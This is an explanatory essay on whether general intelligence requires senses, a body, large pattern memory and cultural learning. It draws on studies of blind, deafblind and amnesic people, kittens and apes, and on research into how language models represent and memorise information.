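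Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech surveyed tasks such as typing and memorising, and found that people typically process only about 10 bits of information a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English adds only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. How hard the typist hits a key adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

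At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's waking hours come to 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. But Zheng and Meister's rate describes what people do, not everything they learn. A child who watches a ball roll behind a sofa and come out the other side has made no choice that would count towards the 10 bits, but she may have learned that objects still exist when she can't see them. LeCun's figure includes signals that the child may never use. Neither figure measures how much a child learns from vision, and nobody has measured it yet.

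Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about 60 million words by the age of five. The typical model LeCun describes trains on 20 trillion words, over 300,000 times as many. Vision can't be the only reason that children need so little language, because blind children also learn to talk without hearing billions of words. Children also inherit a brain that evolved for learning, and they can touch things, act on them and ask questions.

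### What people born blind know

People born blind have received none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes of visual experience. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that they talk like sighted people and show no signs of lacking conceptual knowledge. They may even be better at understanding complicated sentences. One possible reason is that their visual cortex responds to language, which gives them more capacity to process it.

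Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues have studied how much blind people know about things they can't see. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

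Colour was also the property sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might reason, for example, that a bat has skin like other mammals but a shape like a bird. These inferences have limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups in Kim's study judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

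Bedny and other colleagues asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included some for seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and some for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "shimmer". The two groups gave very similar ratings. Blind participants distinguished verbs for a brief look from verbs for a long one, and verbs for flashing light from verbs for steady light.

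Other studies have found that blind and sighted people's concepts differ in detail. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged how similar pairs of living things were, such as a crow and a dove, and their answers matched least for birds. Blind people's brains still had distinct patterns of activity for living things. When participants in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* listed the features of objects and animals, blind people gave fewer perceptual features for animals. In an older study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them, so people can evidently learn a fact from others without using it the way someone who had seen it would.

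None of these differences is a failure to reason. But people born blind still have other sources of information about the physical world, and they learn from people who can see. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes properties that people can learn through another sense, such as shape and size, from those that they can't. Nobody can feel colour, which may partly explain why blind people agreed less with sighted people about it.

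Movement can supply much of the spatial information that vision would otherwise provide. In 1981, Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke described Kelli, a blind two-year-old whom they had led along some of the routes between objects in a room. She could then find her way between the objects along routes she had never taken, because she had worked out from walking where they were.

### People who are both deaf and blind

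Deafblind people lack both senses through which most people receive language. Helen Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so it is unclear how much those months contributed to her later language. Marie Heurtin, who was born deaf and blind in France in 1885, had almost no language when she arrived at a convent school at age ten. A nun taught her a sign for her favourite possession, a knife, by repeatedly taking it away and making the sign on her hands. Heurtin later learned to read Braille.

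More systematic evidence comes from a 1986 study in which the linguist Carol Chomsky tested three deafblind adults. They understood speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the lips and jaw move. Two had been deafblind since infancy and had learned language this way. Their knowledge of English was extensive and in many areas compared well with that of hearing people. People can therefore learn language through touch, which carries far less data than sight.

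These cases make it very unlikely that general intelligence needs sight or hearing. But these people still had touch, and no human case can show whether a mind could do without every sense, because someone with no senses couldn't be taught. All of these learners also had patient teachers who could see and hear. A text-only language model similarly learns from what people with senses wrote, but it has never touched anything, so the success of deafblind learners is only weak evidence that such a model can learn the same things.

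### People born without limbs

Some theories hold that people recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it in the brain's motor system. These theories imply that someone born without hands should struggle to recognise other people's hand actions. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with people born with no arms or very short ones. In eight experiments, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did.

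A later study of people born without arms, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, partly revised that conclusion. The participants again recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else, but they were less accurate when they could see only moving points of light on the actor's body. Having made a movement oneself apparently helps in recognising it when the view is poor, though it isn't necessary otherwise.

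*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes two people who were born with facial paralysis but recognised other people's expressions efficiently. The paper calls this an existence proof that vision can support the ability without imitation. Even one such case is enough to show that recognising expressions doesn't require imitating them.

People born without arms show that recognising an action doesn't require having performed it, which counts against one detailed account of how the body contributes to thought. But they are not examples of minds without bodies, since they can usually see, walk and pick things up with their feet.

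### Kittens that could see but not steer

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens is the classic evidence that an animal sometimes has to move for itself as well as see. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, then put most of the pairs in a lighted cylinder with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and could walk around. The other rode in a small basket, called a gondola, connected to its partner by a bar. When the first kitten walked or turned, the bar moved the second in the same way, so both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the first controlled the movement.

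After an average of about 30 hours in the apparatus, the active kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passive kittens did none of these reliably. They had received almost the same visual data as their partners, but had no chance to learn how their own movements changed what they saw. This is a problem for any argument that considers only the amount of sensory data.

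Held and Hein tested whether kittens could use vision to guide movement. They did not test memory or problem-solving, though the experiment is often cited as evidence that intelligence needs a body. Two days of moving freely in a lighted room were also enough for the passive kittens to behave normally.

Some children, however, have learned about space without walking. In 2002, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, did as well as healthy children on a task that required keeping track of a hidden object's location. The children with the disease couldn't walk, but they could still move their eyes and, to some extent, their hands.

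Acting also lets a learner test its guesses. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-old infants who throw toy after toy from a highchair and watch each one fall. By ten months they have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. LeCun acknowledges that intervention isn't always necessary. Astronomers can predict where the planets will go without being able to move them. A machine that only watches could do the same when the world happens to provide the right evidence.

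### What language models learn without senses

In a 2025 study, Qihui Xu, Ping Li and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or how much they use parts of the body, such as the hands or feet, when they deal with it.

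The models' ratings matched people's best on the non-sensory questions, less well on the sensory ones, and least well on questions about movement. One would expect this order if text conveys emotional and abstract meaning well but leaves out much of what it is like to move. Models also trained on images were closer to people on questions related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, argue that such comparisons can help distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses.

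The comparison with image-trained models is only suggestive, because commercial models differ in many ways besides their training on images. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a later study by Wu and colleagues, in which models' sensory ratings improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. Those ratings are only words and numbers, so text can evidently carry at least some of the missing information. A model that gives unusual ratings for how much people use their feet might also still give sound advice about ladders. Xu and colleagues' findings show that the models describe concepts differently than people do, but they don't identify a task that the models can't learn.

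### Whether text and images lead to the same place

If a model could learn from text the same structure that another model learns from images, vision might be only one way to learn that structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed that this is happening. They reasoned that text and images come from the same world, so models that learn either one well should come to represent that world in similar ways. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of a deeper reality.

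A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's nearest neighbours in both. The two models agree if, for example, a picture of a heron is close to pictures of storks and cranes, and its caption is close to the captions of those same pictures. More capable language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 would mean that all the neighbours matched, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

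*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) further supports the hypothesis. It compares a broad range of vision-only and language-only models and concludes that they converge on a shared meaning that reflects even subtle human judgements. But models could represent words at similar points in space and still use those points differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the direction in a model's internal space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The researchers used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one model's space to another's. After this rotation, the two models' directions roughly matched, even for words left out of the fitting.

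The researchers then took the direction for a word from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the part of a vision–language model that represents a region of an image. This changed which object the model identified in that region but not elsewhere. This result is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the shared structure affects what a model does. But the vision–language model had learned to describe images in words, so some of the match may come from language rather than vision.

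Critics dispute how much of the similarity is real. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues suggesting that some of the apparent agreement is spurious correlation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and finds that untrained models are more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so similar architecture explains part of the resemblance. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so representing a problem similarly did not help them solve it.

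These language models all received the same kind of input, so the comparison does less to weaken claims about text and images. Architecture alone seems unlikely to explain why a model of pictures and a model of captions would both place herons near storks. The evidence suggests that text preserves a useful part of the visible world's structure, though not necessarily all of it. It also doesn't show that the models worked out this structure without help, since people who could see herons wrote the captions.

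Current frontier models can't show whether text alone is enough, because developers also train them on images. The Next Web describes the usual method of turning images into tokens and mixing them with text. When such a model solves a spatial problem, nobody can tell from the answer whether it relied on text, images or both. A clean test would compare two models of similar size, computing budget and training method, with images removed from the training data of only one. This comparison still wouldn't cover movement, because training on photographs gives a model no experience of pushing objects.

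### Abstract work

Text-only models have nevertheless done very difficult abstract work. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that DeepSeekMath-V2, built on a language model trained on text, had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These are the company's own results, and competition problems are narrower than research, but they show that a model can do advanced mathematics without visual experience.

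People provide similar evidence. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old, and in 1711 he became the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. He had learned arithmetic partly by handling physical objects, so his case doesn't show that mathematics is possible without any senses. DeepSeek's model comes closer to showing this, although it learned from text written by mathematicians who had eyes and hands.

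LeCun's list of what language models can't do has changed. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among their weaknesses. He began his 2026 lecture by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win a mathematical olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. He still thinks language models are the wrong approach, but most of his examples of failure now involve the physical world. The claim that AI needs rich senses before it can reason abstractly has become much harder to defend.

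Abstract work still requires a way to check whether an answer is right. A mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can run the code, and a model can do both through text. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games also shows that a system without a body can learn from the results of its own actions. Abstract work therefore doesn't seem to require a body or any senses beyond a channel for text. The main doubt is about subjects people have written very little about, because a system that learns about the world from human writing can't learn what nobody wrote down.

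### Physical work

Physical work requires some way to sense and move things, even if the system only gives instructions to a person, as Ma and Narayanan's online agent does. It is less clear whether a system has to learn through its own body. Much physical skill is hard to put into words. A recipe may say to knead dough until it is elastic, but a beginner has to feel the dough to know when to stop. Hands-on laboratory skill presents the same difficulty.

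The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers do things that people find hard, such as playing chess, than things any small child can do. LeCun argues that this is still true. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without being taught, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no household robot is as capable as either. He also points out that there are no Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, but only within areas the company has chosen.

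In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated two-armed robots to do 50 household tasks, which involved moving between rooms and handling objects over several minutes. The winning system scored 26%, even though the organisers supplied 10,000 human demonstrations and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robotics has improved quickly and a newer system would probably do better, but that score is much further from human ability than AI's best mathematics results that year.

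Robots already have bodies, so their difficulties are not good evidence that intelligence comes from having one. A robot with two arms and several cameras receives far more sensory data than a text-only model but is much less general. Robots may need more practice, better hands or a better way to learn from what they sense. Language models can train on trillions of words people have already written, but no comparable record exists of what it feels like to pick things up.

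LeCun thinks a large part of the answer is a better way to learn from video. A system that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as where each drop will land when a bottle spills. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. In 2025, Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested a JEPA video model on pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The model did better than chance even after training on only one week of video, so it had learned something about solid objects from video alone. However, IntPhys 2 later showed that even the best models still do poorly on harder examples.

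A larger model, V-JEPA 2, comes closer to testing what Held and Hein's passive kittens lacked. Meta's researchers first trained it on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. They then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to teach it how movements change a camera's view. It could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. Like the passive kittens, it got most of its experience by watching, then needed relatively little more to connect vision with movement. But the robot recordings came from other people's experiments, so the model learned from actions it had not chosen.

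Nobody knows how far this method will extend beyond simple tasks, such as picking up a cup, towards complex ones, such as running a kitchen. At present, the evidence favours the function view for physical work. A system needs more detailed data about how actions change things than people usually write down, but it can get some of those data from video and from other machines' movements. The requirement view would gain support if robots kept failing at unfamiliar tasks until they had practised themselves, however much they had watched. If robots learned such tasks from recordings alone, it would be hard to argue that physical skill has to come from a system's own body.

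## Memory for patterns

Some researchers think most intelligence is memory for patterns, and that a mind becomes general by storing a vast number of them and recalling the right one. An experienced cook, for example, remembers what oil looks like when the pan is hot enough, while a beginner has to work it out. If these researchers are right, language models already have the most important of the four features.

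### The case that intelligence is memory

Jeff Hawkins made the best-known version of this case in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. Part of a pattern brings back the rest, as the first notes of a song bring back the melody. The stored version leaves out details such as the key, so people recognise the song when someone sings it higher. Hawkins also asks readers to imagine that somebody has moved their front doorknob by an inch. They would notice as soon as they reached for it, although they never consciously think about the knob, because their brains would have predicted its position.

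Hawkins supports this with an argument about speed. A nerve cell takes about five milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a cat in a photograph within half a second. The longest chain of cells that could contribute is therefore about 100 steps, which Hawkins considers far too few to calculate the answer. He concludes that the brain must retrieve it from memory. But the argument limits only the number of consecutive steps, and millions of cells can work at once in each step. Artificial networks with fewer than 100 layers can recognise cats by calculation.

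In *Superior pattern processing is the essence of the evolved human brain*, the neuroscientist Mark Mattson (2014) notes that human nerve cells look much like those of a mouse and use the same chemical signals, but people have about 100 times as many nerve cells. He infers that people are more intelligent because their larger networks are better at encoding patterns, combining them and passing them on. He thinks this is enough to explain imagination, invention and language.

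Mattson's claim is less informative than it sounds because his definition of pattern processing is so broad. It includes inventing new patterns and using them to make decisions, so it is hard to think of a mental ability that it excludes. He also writes that encoding sights and sounds is necessary but not sufficient for imagination and invention, so he doesn't believe that storing many of them is enough.

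### Chess masters

The classic evidence that experts rely on stored patterns comes from chess. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

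Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw the board as a few familiar groups, or chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Each chunk took up only one place in his short-term memory, so he could remember more of the board without having a better memory in general. They estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, similar to the number of words a well-read adult knows. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that masters have a small advantage even on random boards, probably because these also contain a few familiar groups.

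These experiments are good evidence that a large store of patterns helps make someone an expert, but not that it makes a mind general. The master's advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces no longer formed patterns he knew. Someone entering a new field is in a similar position, since they haven't learned its patterns yet.

Machines can play chess with very different amounts of stored knowledge. The program that beat Kasparov relied mainly on search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained a network on 10 million games in which a strong chess program had scored the possible moves. The network played blitz at grandmaster level without looking beyond its next move. It had to generalise, because most of the positions in its games were new. But the program that scored the training moves did use search, so the network's memory was partly a record of that search.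 In chess, at least, a machine can make up for less stored knowledge with more calculation, as the one-route view predicts.

### Thousands of pictures

People's memory for patterns extends well beyond chess positions. Lionel Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five volunteers 2,000 photographs a day for five days, at five seconds each. He then showed them 160 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. They made 27.2 errors on average, an accuracy of 83%.

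Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. A person who recognizes neither picture will guess right half the time, so there was probably one lucky guess for every error. That means the volunteers didn't remember about 54 of the 160 pairs and did remember 106, or 66%, so Standing estimated that they had retained about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures. In groups that saw only 1,000 items, people retained about 770 ordinary photographs but 615 printed words.

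Standing's volunteers might have remembered only that they had seen a wedding, not which one. Brady, Konkle and colleagues tested this in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008) by showing 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each. The participants then picked the picture they had seen 92.5% of the time when the alternative was a different kind of object, 87.6% when it was another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different state or pose.

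Brady and colleagues suggest that such a large memory store could help with abstract reasoning. Someone who remembers many details can look for a general rule later, without deciding in advance which details will matter. This is plausible, but their experiment tested recognition, not reasoning.

Human picture memory also depends on what people already know. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes a 2022 study in which Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski showed people more than 200 pictures of objects, scrambled until they no longer looked like anything. The participants later recognised only a handful. Like the chess master facing a random board, they could not connect what they saw to anything they knew.

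A large picture memory is not unique to humans either. Joël Fagot and Robert Cook reported in 2006 that two pigeons had learned the correct response to between 800 and 1,200 pictures each. Two baboons had learned at least 3,500 and had not reached their limit after three years. Pigeons can therefore remember many patterns, but they have a far narrower range of skills than humans.

### Completing a pattern from part of it

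In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that can recall a whole pattern from part of it. Each unit in the network is either +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, the network strengthens the connection between two units that usually match across the patterns and makes the connection negative between two units that usually differ. When the network is given an incomplete pattern, each unit switches to +1 or −1 depending on the sum of the other units' values, weighted by their connections to it. The network usually settles into the stored pattern most like the one it was given. A network of 1,000 units can hold only about 138 random patterns, even if a few errors in recall are allowed.

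Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, describe a modern version whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units. Its rule for recall is:

new state = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) ÷ [exp(β x₁·ξ) + … + exp(β x_N·ξ)]

- x₁ to x_N are the stored patterns, each a list of numbers.
- ξ (xi) is the cue.
- xᵢ·ξ measures how similar a stored pattern is to the cue. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.
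- β (beta) controls how strongly the rule favours the best match.
- pᵢ is the share that pattern i contributes to the new state. The shares add up to 1, and the formula that produces them is called a softmax.

Suppose the network has stored three birds, with +1 for each feature a bird has and −1 for each it lacks. A birdwatcher glimpses broad wings and no long neck, but can't see the beak or the feet. The cue is therefore (0, +1, 0, −1), with 0 for whatever she couldn't see. With β set to 1, the results are:

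| Stored bird | Hooked beak | Broad wings | Webbed feet | Long neck | Similarity to cue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Duck | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Swan | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The hawk's share is e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or 7.39 ÷ 9.39. Adding the three patterns in proportion to their shares gives (0.57, 0.79, −0.57, −0.79). The network has filled in a hooked beak and ruled out webbed feet, although the birdwatcher saw neither the beak nor the feet. Applying the rule again to this result raises the hawk's share to 0.96. If β were close to zero, the shares would be nearly equal and the network would return a near-even mix of all three birds.

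### The same formula in language models

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. For each token, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query, and for every token it can attend to, it calculates a key and a value. It compares the query with each key, turns the similarities into shares with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

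attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this formula has the same form as the Hopfield rule. The query is the cue, the keys are the stored patterns, and β is 1 ÷ √d. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) notes that the match is exact only for a single attention unit, or head, that leaves its inputs untransformed. A Hopfield network returns the same patterns it used for matching, but in a working model the keys and values are usually different, so the model can match a token on one property and retrieve another.

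Neuroscientists have long suspected that part of the hippocampus completes patterns in roughly the way Hopfield described. Even so, the shared formula is weak evidence that brains and language models think alike. Hopfield's network already greatly simplified the brain, and Ramsauer and colleagues chose their version partly because its smooth equations make it easy to train inside an artificial network. Its match with attention therefore reveals little about nerve cells.

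The match also doesn't support the claim that a vast store makes a mind general, because attention retrieves material from the context window, while most of what a model learned from training is in its weights. Mor Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that other layers of a transformer, whose contents come from training, also work by matching. Each unit in these layers responds to certain patterns in the text and makes particular next words more likely. If they are right, recall by similarity is important to a model's long-term knowledge too, although those layers don't use the Hopfield formula.

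This kind of recall is also limited to what the network has stored. If the birdwatcher saw a penguin, the network in the example could return only a hawk, a duck, a swan or a mixture of the three. A language model can do much more because it applies many different transformations, one after another. Its generality must therefore depend partly on how it learned to transform and combine what it recalls.

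### How much a language model stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training it on random text. They chose each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 11 bits to specify one token and 704 bits to specify a sequence of 64. Random text has no rules to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. For N sequences:

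bits memorised = 704 × N − bits still needed to specify the sequences with the model's help

If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, for example, encoding each token still takes 1 bit. The model has then memorised 10 of each token's 11 bits, or 640 bits per sequence. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

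Models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of digits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

If the same figure holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That model could have kept only about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't be a copy of its training text.

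The researchers then trained models on real text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One possible explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. This suggests that limited capacity can push a model towards more general knowledge. But larger models also tend to be more capable, so generality probably depends on the balance between data and capacity.

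Estimates of how much a model can memorise per weight depend on what it memorises. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small networks to memorise random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits, based on how quickly people take in and forget material. By a rough comparison, a model with 8 billion weights could hold nearly 30 times as much, but few people would call a model of that size generally intelligent. But Landauer counted only what people could show on memory tests, and the brain may store far more in order to see, move and speak.

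### Extraordinary memory and ordinary reasoning

Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one is the main argument against equating storage with generality. A printed table can correctly list the product of every pair of two-digit numbers, but it is no help with three-digit numbers because it contains answers and no method. Adding more answers would make the table cover more products without giving it any ability to learn.

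Language models can apply what they have stored to new cases, so they are not lookup tables. But storing a lot did not make them good at every unfamiliar task. Their first scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, were very low.

In *Creating Intelligence*, Peter Overmann (2026) proposes that the cortex works by matching partial patterns, and he calls this the fundamental engine of cognition. But he considers accumulated knowledge a poor measure of general intelligence because, he argues, children are as intelligent as adults but know less. He overstates the point, since children get better at reasoning as they grow up, but a six-year-old who knows very little can still learn an unfamiliar game.

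Research on people with extraordinary memories supports the same conclusion. In a study that Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published in 1980, a student of average intelligence practised remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79, mostly because he learned to treat groups of digits as running times. The large store of patterns he had built for digits did not help him with letters, of which he could remember only about six.

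The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria spent decades studying Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long tables of numbers years after seeing them. Luria once gave him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it as he would any other table, without noticing the rule. He also had trouble understanding metaphors and recognising faces, because the details distracted him.

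These cases show that exceptional memory doesn't produce exceptional reasoning, but not that any kind of memory is dispensable, because both men also had the ordinary knowledge people use to speak and get through the day.

### Knowledge without memory for events

Developmental amnesia comes closer to showing that a mind can do without memory for events. It results from damage to the hippocampus early in life, often caused by a lack of oxygen around birth. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were roughly half the normal size. The three had severe difficulty remembering events, but their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge were about normal.

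Jon, who has developmental amnesia, travels to the researchers' London laboratory by underground and normally takes the lift up from the platform. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe, in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, a day when the lift was broken and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had no memory of the climb, but he knew his usual routine.

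The 18 patients in the largest group that Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe had an average IQ of 95, close to the population average of 100. On a memory scale that also averages 100, they scored 61 and a comparison group scored 108. The patients had good vocabularies and did well on a test of which pictures belong together.

But they learn new facts slowly. In one experiment, Jon and a group of volunteers studied facts that none of them knew. The volunteers needed about three attempts to learn them reliably, whereas Jon could recall only half after six. Twelve weeks later he had caught up, mainly because the volunteers had forgotten so much. He remembered 17% of the facts from the first session, and they remembered 20%.

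Jon's condition also makes everyday life difficult. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he has a verbal IQ of 108 and had found a job as a gardener's assistant, but that his poor memory makes it hard for him to work. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* adds that young people with the condition lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and depend heavily on their families.

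Developmental amnesia therefore shows that a person can acquire language, broad knowledge and normal reasoning with very little memory for events. It does not show that a mind can do without pattern memory or lasting learning, because these patients have a large store of facts and meanings, and Jon learned his after his injury. Some hippocampal tissue survives in these patients, and *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* questions whether their knowledge is entirely normal.

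Damage in adulthood separates the two kinds of memory in another way. A man known as K.C. lost almost all of both hippocampi in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer re-experience events from any part of his life, but he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, and his general intellectual ability remained intact. His case suggests that an adult, like a language model with frozen weights, can go on reasoning without memory for events by using knowledge acquired earlier.

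Semantic dementia is the nearest human case to losing the store of patterns itself. This disease damages the front of the temporal lobes and gradually destroys what people know about words, objects and other people. Early on, patients often remember recent events fairly well and perform normally on puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Some are still good at jigsaws. But they may not know what a corkscrew is for, and as the disease progresses they can do fewer and fewer of the tasks that depend on such knowledge.

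Some kinds of reasoning therefore survive the loss of much stored knowledge, but the range of tasks a person can handle shrinks. General intelligence requires a wide range, so it probably needs a large store of patterns somewhere. A machine could keep much of this knowledge in documents instead of its weights, as the function view allows, but it would still need enough knowledge in its weights to choose the right document and understand it. Someone with advanced semantic dementia, for example, gets little use from a dictionary because they have also forgotten the words in the definitions.

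## Learning from others across generations

Almost everything an adult knows came from other people. Someone who knows what a corkscrew is for probably saw another person use one, and very few phone owners could explain how to make a phone. Much of the generality of human intelligence may therefore come from culture rather than the individual brain. Researchers can't raise children in isolation to find out how much, so they rely on indirect evidence.

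### Toddlers and apes

The best-known comparison comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school.

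Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward after the experimenter moved it. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have more brainpower, but mainly on the social ones if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
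|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Physical: quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Physical: causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social: learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Social: communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Social: understanding goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

On average, children and chimpanzees each got 68% of the physical trials right. On the social trials, the children got 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. When the task was to use a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children.

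Herrmann and colleagues concluded that small children understand the physical world about as well as apes do, but have a special ability to learn what people around them know, which then transforms the rest of their thinking. The researchers expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor, which also counts against the idea that humans are just apes with more brainpower.

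The social result depends heavily on learning from a demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes and tools. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might specialise in reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

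The experiment also compared toddlers, whose brains still had a lot of growing to do, with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. A human adult would do much better on the physical tasks, but the experiment can't separate how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from growing up.

Culture may also have changed the brain. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems. One explanation is that animals with more chances to learn from others evolved to be better learners in general, including when alone. But the study compared only two species, which may differ for other reasons.

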